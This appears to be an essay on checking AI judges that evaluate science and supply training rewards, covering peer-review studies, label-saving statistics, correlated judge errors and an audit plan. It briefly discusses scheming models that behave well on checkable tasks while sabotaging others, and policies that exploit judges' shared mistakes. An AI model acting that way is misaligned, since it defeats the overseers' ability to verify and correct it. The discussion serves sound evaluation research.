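A judge that sees only a report's text may be unable to tell whether the data are real. Suppose two teams report the same measurement of the heat that salt absorbs when it dissolves, but one ran the experiment and the other invented plausible numbers. If the reports are equally convincing, the judge will pick the real one half the time, however good it is at chemistry. A stronger judge would detect more of the small irregularities that invented data often contain, but a stronger model could also write a report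 with fewer of them.

A judge with tools can sometimes gather the evidence itself. Pielke's *The Coming Replication Revolution* describes giving an AI system a paper and its data, then having it write the code, rebuild the figures and compare its numbers with the published ones. This can expose a wrongly defined variable or observations that the authors dropped without explanation.

Pielke also recounts a dispute over an anonymous, AI-assisted audit of 138 papers by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman. The auditors listed 147 serious problems and classified 53 as major defects and 94 as "major contested choices". They concluded that the direction of the main results generally held up but that their size often did not. Zucman called the audit an "AI hit job", and the auditors did not publish their code or data, so outsiders cannot easily check the count. If the classification is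 roughly right, recalculation could not settle almost two-thirds of the problems. Rerunning an analysis can show how much an estimate changes under a different assumption, but economists still have to argue about which assumption is better.

Rerunning an analysis can't show whether the people who collected the data recorded it honestly. If checking a claim requires a measurement nobody has made, someone has to make it first.

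In some cases developers would not want to produce the evidence. The talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of judging whether a long series of actions by an AI agent harmed anybody. Carrying out the actions would answer the question but could harm someone.

The judge may also need to know something about the author. Carlsmith, who helped write Anthropic's constitution for Claude, discusses this in an essay on using AI for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. He distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. A reader who can't check a string theory textbook line by line may still trust it after learning that competent physicists wrote it in good faith. Researchers routinely rely on this kind of evidence about colleagues, but they have much less of it about AI systems.

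Developers can look for it by testing how a model behaves on tasks they can check, or by studying its internal workings. Carlsmith treats scheming, in which an AI deliberately misleads people in pursuit of power, as a separate and harder problem. A scheming model could behave well on tasks people can check and sabotage research they can't. It might also be the judge, in which case greater knowledge would not make its verdicts more trustworthy.

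### Outcomes that lie years ahead

Nobody can look up whether a new research idea will prove valuable, so researchers test an AI judge's verdicts on this question by comparing them with something they can observe sooner.

*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) tests models' judgements of finance conference papers against whether one of three leading journals published the paper within two years. The Scientist's *AI Assistant Tool QED Scores bioRxiv Preprint Quality* describes a larger project, in which an AI system scored 57,455 biology preprints (papers posted before peer review) for originality and validity. In a check on almost 3,000 preprints that journals had since published, higher scores tended to go with higher-ranking journals, but there were clear mismatches in both directions.

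Publication is a real outcome, but it mainly reflects editors' and reviewers' opinions of a paper, which are also guesses about its value. A judge that had learned which topics were fashionable could predict their decisions well and still be poor at recognising ideas that would matter in ten years.

A test built from failed research comes closer to measuring the real outcome. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent build Graveyard Bench, a set of tasks based on medical practices that later trials overturned, clinical trials that did not support their hypotheses, and psychology findings that other researchers could not reproduce. A model proposes a research idea and loses marks if earlier work has already shown the idea to be a dead end. Claude Opus 5 scored 84.4 out of 100 on the harder of two versions.

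These failures are on the public record, so a model can avoid them by remembering them. That is useful, since proposing a treatment that has already failed wastes money. But testing whether a model avoids them measures its knowledge of the past, so a high score is only weak evidence that it can tell good untried ideas from bad ones.

The same project gives some evidence that people are still better than models at judging what is worth doing. When the agent chose what to test and how, Claude Opus 5 scored 98 on the resulting test, so the test was too easy to be informative. When a person gave one sentence of direction, Opus 5 scored 83.1 on one set of tasks and 90.7 on another. With detailed direction, the scores fell to 65.9 and 84.4. The detailed version also came with a selection of source material, so the person's judgement may not be the only reason the scores fell. The researchers ran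 the unaided version only once, and they expect the results to change as models improve.

A stronger model may well forecast the value of research better than people do. But developers would have to wait years to confirm this, and training with AI feedback needs many thousands of verdicts. Carlsmith notes the same problem with business strategies, where profit eventually shows clearly whether a strategy worked, but the data are scarce and arrive slowly.

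### An experiment on peer reviews

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI wrote better reviews of research papers than human reviewers did. This suggests that AI judgement on whole papers is not much weaker than human judgement. King and Worthington run rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to review drafts before journal submission, and King told Inside Higher Ed that they had expected the study to justify human reviewing.

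They took 134 human reviews of 124 papers submitted to the service between 2019 and 2026, and had Claude Opus write a matching review for each. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the two reviews in each pair. Three former editors of leading journals also ranked ten randomly chosen pairs. GPT-5.5 and the editors used the criteria rapidPeer uses for its own reviews.

GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in every pair, and the editors preferred it 87 percent of the time, or in 26 of 30 rankings if each editor ranked all ten pairs. AI reviews also had higher average ratings in all seven areas assessed, including methods, theory and the discussion of weaknesses.

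Musgrave, an academic who reviews for international relations journals, objects that neither the editors nor GPT-5.5 had the original papers. They could judge whether a review was clear, thorough and well argued, but not whether its criticisms were true. For example, a review might fault a chemistry paper for ignoring the heat that table salt gives off as it dissolves, when dissolving table salt actually absorbs heat. The criticism sounds well informed, so a reader who didn't have the paper or know the chemistry might prefer that review to one that found nothing wrong.

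The study also had no control to separate the effect of a review's style from that of its content. The researchers could, for example, have rewritten the human reviews in the AI's style and repeated the comparison. Using a judge from a different company reduces the risk that a model favoured its own writing, and the editors' agreement reduces it further. But people and models may both prefer a polished review that covers everything.

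Musgrave further argues that a good human review picks out the few points that should decide what happens to the paper, rather than trying to cover everything. A rubric that rates seven areas will tend to reward reviews that list more points. The editors' sample was also very small for a claim that AI reviews now "dominate" human ones.

Earlier comparisons of human and AI reviews are inconclusive. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In another study, two editors at a cardiology journal rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which reviews AI had written, and preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria. The two studies used different models and measured different things.

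The experiment is good evidence that editors find AI reviews more useful to read, but much weaker evidence that AI reviewers judge the science better, because none of its measures depend on whether the science was right. The test with planted errors in clinical trials is more informative about how well AI reviewers judge the science, since the researchers knew where the errors were.

Musgrave also had Claude Opus 5.5 review King and Worthington's paper and, with the paper to hand, agreed with the review's criticism that they had generalised too far from a limited sample. An AI review like this can be valuable without being a reliable verdict, because someone with the evidence can decide whether the problems it raises are real. Stanford HAI's *AI’s Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026) describes a similar division of labour, citing computer scientist James Zou's finding that AI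 is very good at spotting gaps but that people are still needed for judgement calls.

### Empirical and conceptual research

Some research may be hard for anyone to evaluate. Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people check it. What he calls "number go up" work has a single clear measure of success, such as how well a language model predicts text. In most natural science, scientists have to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but they can test their interpretations with further experiments and check some of their reasoning with mathematics. Conceptual research has neither kind of check. People evaluate it by thinking and arguing, and no later result shows who was right. His examples include philosophy, predictions about the long-term future, and parts of alignment research such as overall plans for making advanced AI safe.

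He thinks people have a good record of evaluating empirical science but a fairly poor one of evaluating conceptual work, where experts disagree for a very long time. He is therefore more optimistic about automating empirical alignment research than conceptual alignment research, where evaluation failures worry him most.

The difference matters for AI feedback because it affects whether measurements can expose a judge's mistakes. If a judge keeps rewarding a false theory about salt and ice, somebody can put salt on ice and measure the temperature. But there may never be a measurement that contradicts a persuasive but mistaken argument about the nature of agency, even if the judge keeps rewarding it.

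One reply is that people face the same difficulty. Philosophers have no answer key, yet they referee papers and hire colleagues, and some of their judgements are better than chance. An AI judge that matched the best of them would be no worse than the present system. Another reason for hope, from *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that evaluating alignment research should be easier than producing it. Carlsmith also finds current models decent at philosophy, and notes that conceptual work doesn't have to wait for slow experiments.

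He takes the reply seriously but sees two problems with it. People evaluating a colleague's argument usually have good reason to think the colleague is trying to get it right, but they may not have this assurance about an AI. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so a developer who wants AI work "at the level of top human experts" must first decide which experts to believe.

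Training makes the comparison with human referees even less favourable. Reinforcement learning produces thousands of answers for one judge and reinforces whatever that judge scores highly, whereas a human author writes a handful of papers a year for many different referees. A standard that is good enough for refereeing could therefore fail in training, as rubrics with missing items did.

Carlsmith proposes automating empirical alignment research first and using it to improve the methods for evaluating everything else. Some purely conceptual questions also become empirical. Researchers could once only argue about whether AI systems might deceive their developers, but can now test it experimentally. A stronger model could speed this up by finding testable consequences of arguments that nobody had known how to test.

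### Labels as evidence and labels as authority

Conceptual questions may have right answers even if nobody can confirm them. For some criteria, though, the choice itself partly determines the standard. Coyne (2026) makes this distinction in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* for the people who label answers in RLHF, and describes three roles they can have.

In the role he calls extension, labellers apply the designers' standards to cases the designers have no time to judge. In the evidence role, labellers report on something independent of the designers, such as whether a claim is true or what a community finds offensive. In the authority role, their choice gives the designers a reason to act whether or not the choice is correct, much as a vote does.

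| | Extension | Evidence about a fact | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to ask | People likely to judge as the designers would | People who know the subject | A random or representative group |
| A suitable question | Which answer best fits company policy? | Is this answer true? | Should the system be able to give this answer? |
| How to check the labels | Compare them with the designers' own | See whether labellers agree | Agreement is not expected |
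| If the designers disagree | They can overrule the labellers | They should reconsider, but may still disagree | They should normally accept the result |

An AI judge can take on the first two roles. The judge in the 2022 version of Constitutional AI extended standards that researchers had written. A judge of scientific accuracy supplies evidence, which a measurement can overrule. A model might also predict very accurately how a community would vote on a question, but even a perfect opinion poll doesn't give people the decision the way an election does.

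On Coyne's account, labellers have authority because they are representative of the population and the designers have agreed to be bound by their choices. A model would not gain that authority by producing better rankings. People could perhaps delegate a decision to a model, as governments do to independent agencies. The model's rankings would then have authority because people had agreed to accept them, and those people could withdraw their agreement even if the model had made no mistake.

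The same issue arises in peer review. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts that AI reviews can help improve a paper but wants an accountable editor to decide what to publish. King himself asked, "Should OpenAI and Anthropic be deciding what's good science?" Musgrave describes a common objection to AI review, that writing a discipline's current standards into prompts would lock in whichever views were dominant when AI review began. That could happen even if the model applied the prompts perfectly.

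Coyne recommends splitting a task into parts and treating each according to the role it requires. In the Rwandan study, how likely an answer is to cause harm is a factual question that patient records could in principle settle. It is partly up to patients and health authorities to decide how much risk is acceptable when the nearest hospital is hours away. Demographic bias seems to involve both kinds of question. A judge can learn to detect that an answer recommends cheaper treatment for poorer patients, but it cannot look up whether this is unfair or simply realistic.

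To score scientific accuracy, a developer has to decide how much each fact matters as well as which claims are true. The rubric for the salt question gives a weight of 0.9 to avoiding the false claim about heat and 0.3 to mentioning that salt stops working in severe cold. Chemistry establishes both facts but not the weights. A chemistry teacher might keep these weights, while a road agency in a cold region might reverse them, because a crew that doesn't know salt's limits could spread it at −25 °C and leave the road icy.

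## How can a judge be checked without grading everything by hand?

The direct way to check a judge is to compare its verdicts with correct labels, but in a new scientific domain, the judge was meant to replace those labels.

Another model can supply some of the labels needed to check a judge, but some hand labelling is unavoidable, so developers need to know how few human labels are enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that human experts scored only 15 of its 54 reference items, while a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. Its agreement figures therefore mostly compare one model with another. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), rewards rose on both training and held-out questions, but the same judge supplied both sets of rewards, and the researchers had no independent measure of its agreement with people.

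### Correcting the judge's average

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a policy's answers are scientifically accurate. The judge accepts 85 percent of 20,000 answers, but it may be too lenient. Experts label another 400 randomly chosen answers. Among these, the judge accepts 50 wrong answers and rejects 20 correct ones, so it accepts 30 too many out of 400, or 7.5 percentage points. Subtracting this from 85 percent gives an estimate of 77.5 percent.

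With 1 for a correct or accepted answer and 0 otherwise, the calculation is

estimate = average verdict on the large set + average of (truth − verdict) on the labelled set

This estimate is correct on average whatever the judge's faults, because the second term cancels any bias in the first. The only requirement is that the labelled answers are a random sample of the same policy's answers. Statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows how many labels it can save.

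Take a policy that answers 80 percent of questions correctly and a judge that is wrong about 15 percent of the answers, equally often in both directions. Out of 1,000 answers:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 725 | 75 |
| Wrong answers | 75 | 125 |

The number of labels needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance of whatever the developer averages. Without the judge, the developer averages the labels, which have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. With the correction, the developer averages the differences between truth and verdict. These are +1 for 7.5 percent of answers, −1 for another 7.5 percent, and 0 for the rest, so their variance is 0.15. If judge verdicts are practically free, the developer needs about 6 percent fewer labels for the same precision (0.15/0.16 ≈ 0.94).

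The plain correction gives this judge too much influence. A weight, λ, can reduce it:

estimate = average truth on the labelled set + λ × (average verdict on the large set − average verdict on the labelled set)

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best λ is the covariance of truth and verdict divided by the variance of the verdicts. Here 80 percent of answers are correct, the judge accepts 80 percent, and 72.5 percent are both correct and accepted. The covariance is therefore 0.725 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.085, the variance of the verdicts is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the best λ is about 0.53. The share of labels it saves equals the squared correlation between truth and verdict, which is 0.53², or about 28 percent. A job that needs 1,000 labels without the judge needs about 938 with the plain correction and 718 with the best λ.

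The saving is modest because the judge is weaker than its 85 percent accuracy suggests. It accepts 75 of the 200 wrong answers, and accepting every answer would already give 80 percent accuracy. If the judge were wrong about only 5 percent of answers, again split equally between accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones, the best weighting would save about 71 percent.

### A limit on how many labels a judge can save

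Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can cut the number of labels needed by at most half, however many verdicts it gives. Accuracy here means the share of correct verdicts for the judge and the share of correct answers for the model.

The theorem assumes that the judge is right at least half the time and that the truth and the judge's verdict are both yes-or-no. It also assumes that the developer labels a random sample and uses an unbiased estimation method that doesn't model which questions are harder. For judges that give probabilities, Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit on the weighted correction.

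An example with a better policy shows why the limit is one half. Suppose the policy and the judge are both right 95 percent of the time. Among 100 answers, 5 are wrong, and the judge makes 5 mistakes. The most useful judge with this accuracy would reject all 5 wrong answers and mistakenly reject 5 correct ones. The 90 accepted answers are then all correct, and half of the 10 rejected answers are correct. The remaining variance is 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, compared with 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 without the judge, so the judge reduces the number of labels needed by 47 percent. As both accuracies approach 100 percent, the reduction approaches one half.

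The general proof uses the same comparison. When a policy is nearly always right, its labels vary only because of a few wrong answers, and a judge that makes at least as many mistakes as the policy leaves at least half of that variation unexplained. It also matters whether the judge's mistakes are accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones. A judge that accepted all 100 answers would also be right 95 percent of the time, but it would save no labels.

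The limit loosens if the judge is more accurate than the policy. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the policy could save up to three-quarters of the labels. In the earlier example, the judge was 85 percent accurate and the policy 80 percent, but the judge saved only 28 percent of the labels.

Dorner and colleagues also measured how much hand grading a judge could save on two benchmarks, one of multiple-choice knowledge questions and one of chat. With yes-or-no verdicts, a judge could save less than half, except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Judges have improved greatly since then, but so have the models they evaluate, and the theorem depends on the difference between them. A judge is most likely to exceed the limit where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, for example when it has a trusted reference or can run code.

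### Measuring a policy and training one

For a policy that is right about 80 percent of the time, 250 random labels are enough to estimate its accuracy to within about 5 points either way, and 1,000 labels are enough to estimate it to within 2.5. A judge no better than the policy could at best halve the number of labels needed, to 125 and 500. Each new version of the policy has to be measured separately, so new labels are needed throughout training.

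Skipping the correction becomes riskier as the policy surpasses the judge in accuracy. Dorner and colleagues considered several models that correctly answer every yes-or-no question the judge does, plus some that the judge gets wrong. Grading these models against the judge's answers ranks them in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy, because each extra question a model gets right is counted as a mistake.

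The theorem doesn't directly limit training, which needs rewards that favour better answers but not an accurate estimate of the policy's average quality. The judge in the first example accepts 91 percent of correct answers and 37.5 percent of wrong ones, which gives it a J of 0.53, and the model of Rad and colleagues requires only a J above zero. So this judge could train a policy well even though it saves only 28 percent of the labels, provided its errors weren't concentrated in answers the policy learned to produce. The developer would still need labels to check whether they were.

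### Why old labels can mislead

A developer might hope to measure the judge's error rates once, before training, and reuse them. The usual correction for this is

accuracy = (acceptance rate − share of wrong answers accepted) / J

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested what happens when the same judge error rates are used to correct two models' scores. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of two judges put Gemma about 12 points behind. After the shared correction, Gemma was 22 points behind with one judge and 33 with the other, and the confidence intervals excluded the true difference.

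The judges were much better at grading Qwen's answers (J of 0.38 and 0.53) than Gemma's (0.09 and 0.18). Dividing by such a small J magnifies any mismatch. When J is 0.1, an error of 1 point becomes 10. The weighted correction, which used labels from each model's own answers, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 13 to 15 points. When J is close to zero, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than looking for a more favourable formula.

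An early and a late version of a policy can differ as much as two separate models. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiments, answers nearly tripled in length even with the stronger judge. Labels from the start of training are therefore a poor guide to the judge's errors at the end.

Better statistical methods can produce somewhat better estimates from a small set of new labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports that methods such as the weighted correction gave intervals about three times narrower than the formula that divides by J. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) grouped answers by the judge's confidence and used the labels to restrict the judge's error rates to a plausible range. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 30 percent compared with the best alternative, mostly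 when there were few labels. The method achieves this by allowing a little bias, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

### More consensus, but no closer to people

Developers can measure agreement among several judges without labels. If the judges disagree, the rubric may be ambiguous, and a model could rewrite the unclear parts until the judges agree. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested this idea with five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

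Claude Opus 5.5 first split each rubric into small criteria. It then rewrote the ones on which the judges most often gave different verdicts, using the judges' explanations and no human labels. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of other criteria in the same way.

On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The control changed this agreement very little, so disagreement showed where the judges read the rubric differently. But the judges' agreement with expert ratings changed by −0.007, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021. In medical conversations and general chat, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standard Han and Kim had set in advance.

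Disagreement between judges can show that a criterion has two readings, but not which one the experts intended. Suppose some judges credit an answer that only implies ice can melt below 0 °C, while others require the answer to say so. Rewriting the criterion to specify either reading would make the judges agree, even if chemists reject that reading. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find ambiguous criteria and a few human labels to decide what those criteria should mean.

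Three of the five judges and the editor were Claude models, which may have made the rewrites easier for the Claude judges to agree on. The medical test was also weak, because the edited criteria covered only 15 percent of its items.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Combining judges from different companies helps less when they make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each judge was between 91 and 93 percent accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Shared errors occurred 7.7 times as often as they would among independent judges.

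A standard formula converts this correlation, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For three judges and a ρ of 0.56, the result is 1.4. If three judges with 92 percent accuracy made independent errors, their majority would be right about 98 percent of the time. The actual figure was 93.3 percent.

Using models from different companies did not solve the problem, because errors were about as correlated between companies as among three of Google's Gemini models. Strong models shared far fewer errors with small open models, and adding five of these to six strong ones raised the effective number of models from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were much less accurate, and the mixed panel's majority was right less often than that of the three strong models alone.

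*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar pattern with nine older judges, from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, and the label chosen by a majority of 100 people counted as correct. Together, the nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. When they all agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right almost always. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. People also disagreed about some of these items, but item difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

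These results show that it isn't enough for experts to check only the answers on which judges disagree, though this would save work. They would miss every mistake the judges share, and a policy can exploit those mistakes without causing any disagreement.

### What reliability statistics measure

Some researchers report a reliability coefficient from educational testing that can also be computed without labels. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that this coefficient may mostly reflect the test material. In the study, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten claims. Zhu had constructed the answers so that the correct verdicts were known. The coefficient, KR-20, was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts on 180 answers and 0.523 for the correct verdicts.

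KR-20 measures whether the items on a checklist rank the answers consistently. It rises when the answers differ more in overall quality, even if the judge is no more accurate. In Zhu's simulations, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 for a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.7 percent, depending on how much the answers varied in quality. A judge that repeats the same mistake throughout an answer can also raise KR-20.

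Comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct ones was far more informative. The judge was lenient: it accepted 10.4 percent of missing claims and rejected 0.1 percent of present ones. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer can see which items to rewrite first.

### An audit for a new scientific domain

Two specialists in the field should label each item separately, without seeing the judge's verdict, and a third should settle their disagreements. Crowdworkers cannot replace them if they are less accurate than the policy, because the theorem on label savings also applies to crowdworkers. The specialists should be free to look up sources and run calculations, and they need a written definition of the criterion. Chehbouni and colleagues found that studies using the same set of human ratings gave their judges different definitions of fluency, and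 one gave none.

Experts make mistakes too, so they should recheck cases where they disagree with the judge. They should also recheck a random sample of cases where they agree with the judge, because otherwise every correction would move their labels toward the judge's.

The sample sizes below are a reasonable starting point for a policy that is right about 80 percent of the time. Each sample should come from the current policy's answers to questions kept out of training.

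| What to label | Number | What it measures | When to stop training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 250 | The policy's accuracy, to within about 5 points | Accuracy has clearly fallen, or hasn't risen over two checks while the judge's score has |
| Random pairs | 100 | The judge's ranking accuracy, to within about 9 points | The interval includes 50 percent |
| Answers the judge scores highest | 100 | Errors that training is likely to reinforce | They are no more accurate than the random answers |

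The developer should sample the highest-scoring answers separately because a rare error among them can dominate training. These answers are not typical, so the developer should leave them out of the estimate of the judge's overall accuracy. If the domain has several subfields, the random sample should cover all of them. Fifty answers from one subfield give the judge's accuracy there only to within about 11 percentage points, but that is enough to detect a serious failure.

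A judge's preferences for length or style need a separate check. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparisons alone cannot separate the quality of answers from a judge's preference for how they are presented. One remedy it proposes is to pair different presentations of the same answer. For example, the developer can lengthen an answer without changing its claims and see whether the judge prefers the longer version.

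The first round of labelling should happen before training. Training shouldn't start if the judge fails the test on pairs or the specialists can't agree on what counts as accurate. The second round should come early, after about 50 steps. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a judge accepted a solution at step 57 that added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. Over 150 steps, the small policy that wrote it gained about 5 points on new problems when correct labels supplied the reward, but made no clear gain when the judge supplied it. After the second round, labelling every 100 steps is sensible, with an extra round whenever the judge's scores or the length of answers change sharply.

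A stronger judge can check for problems between rounds of labelling, but it should not be the same model as the policy. *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025) tested judges on repeatedly revised advice for rice growers. The best judge came within one revision of the version experts liked most in 87.5 percent of cases. The worst judge, which was the model that had written the advice, did so in 12.5 percent. If the stronger judge flags a problem, the next round of labelling should happen sooner.

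The judge may also change if its provider updates it. Rerunning it on a fixed set of labelled answers will reveal this. *Who Drifted* (2026) develops a formal test that uses human labels to distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the system being evaluated.

If a developer has set a limit on wrong answers, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives a formula that converts it into a limit on the judge's rejections:

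rejection limit = share of correct answers rejected + J × limit on wrong answers

The judge in the first example rejects 9.4 percent of correct answers and has a J of 0.53. If at most 10 percent of a policy's answers may be wrong, the judge should reject no more than about 15 percent of them. This calculation is reliable only with error rates from the latest round of labels, and a policy with a rejection rate close to the limit needs more labels before anyone can call it safe.

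Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. If ten independent tests each have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40 percent. *CELEUS* (2026) discusses confidence intervals that stay valid however often a developer checks the results and whenever they decide to stop.

A run of 450 steps would need six rounds and about 2,700 labelled items. Labelling that many items is a lot of work for specialists, but the total is less than 2 percent of the AI comparisons that Bai and colleagues used for harmlessness. When a check fails, the developer should return to the last version that passed and use the new labels to find out whether the judge misapplied the criteria or the criteria left something out.
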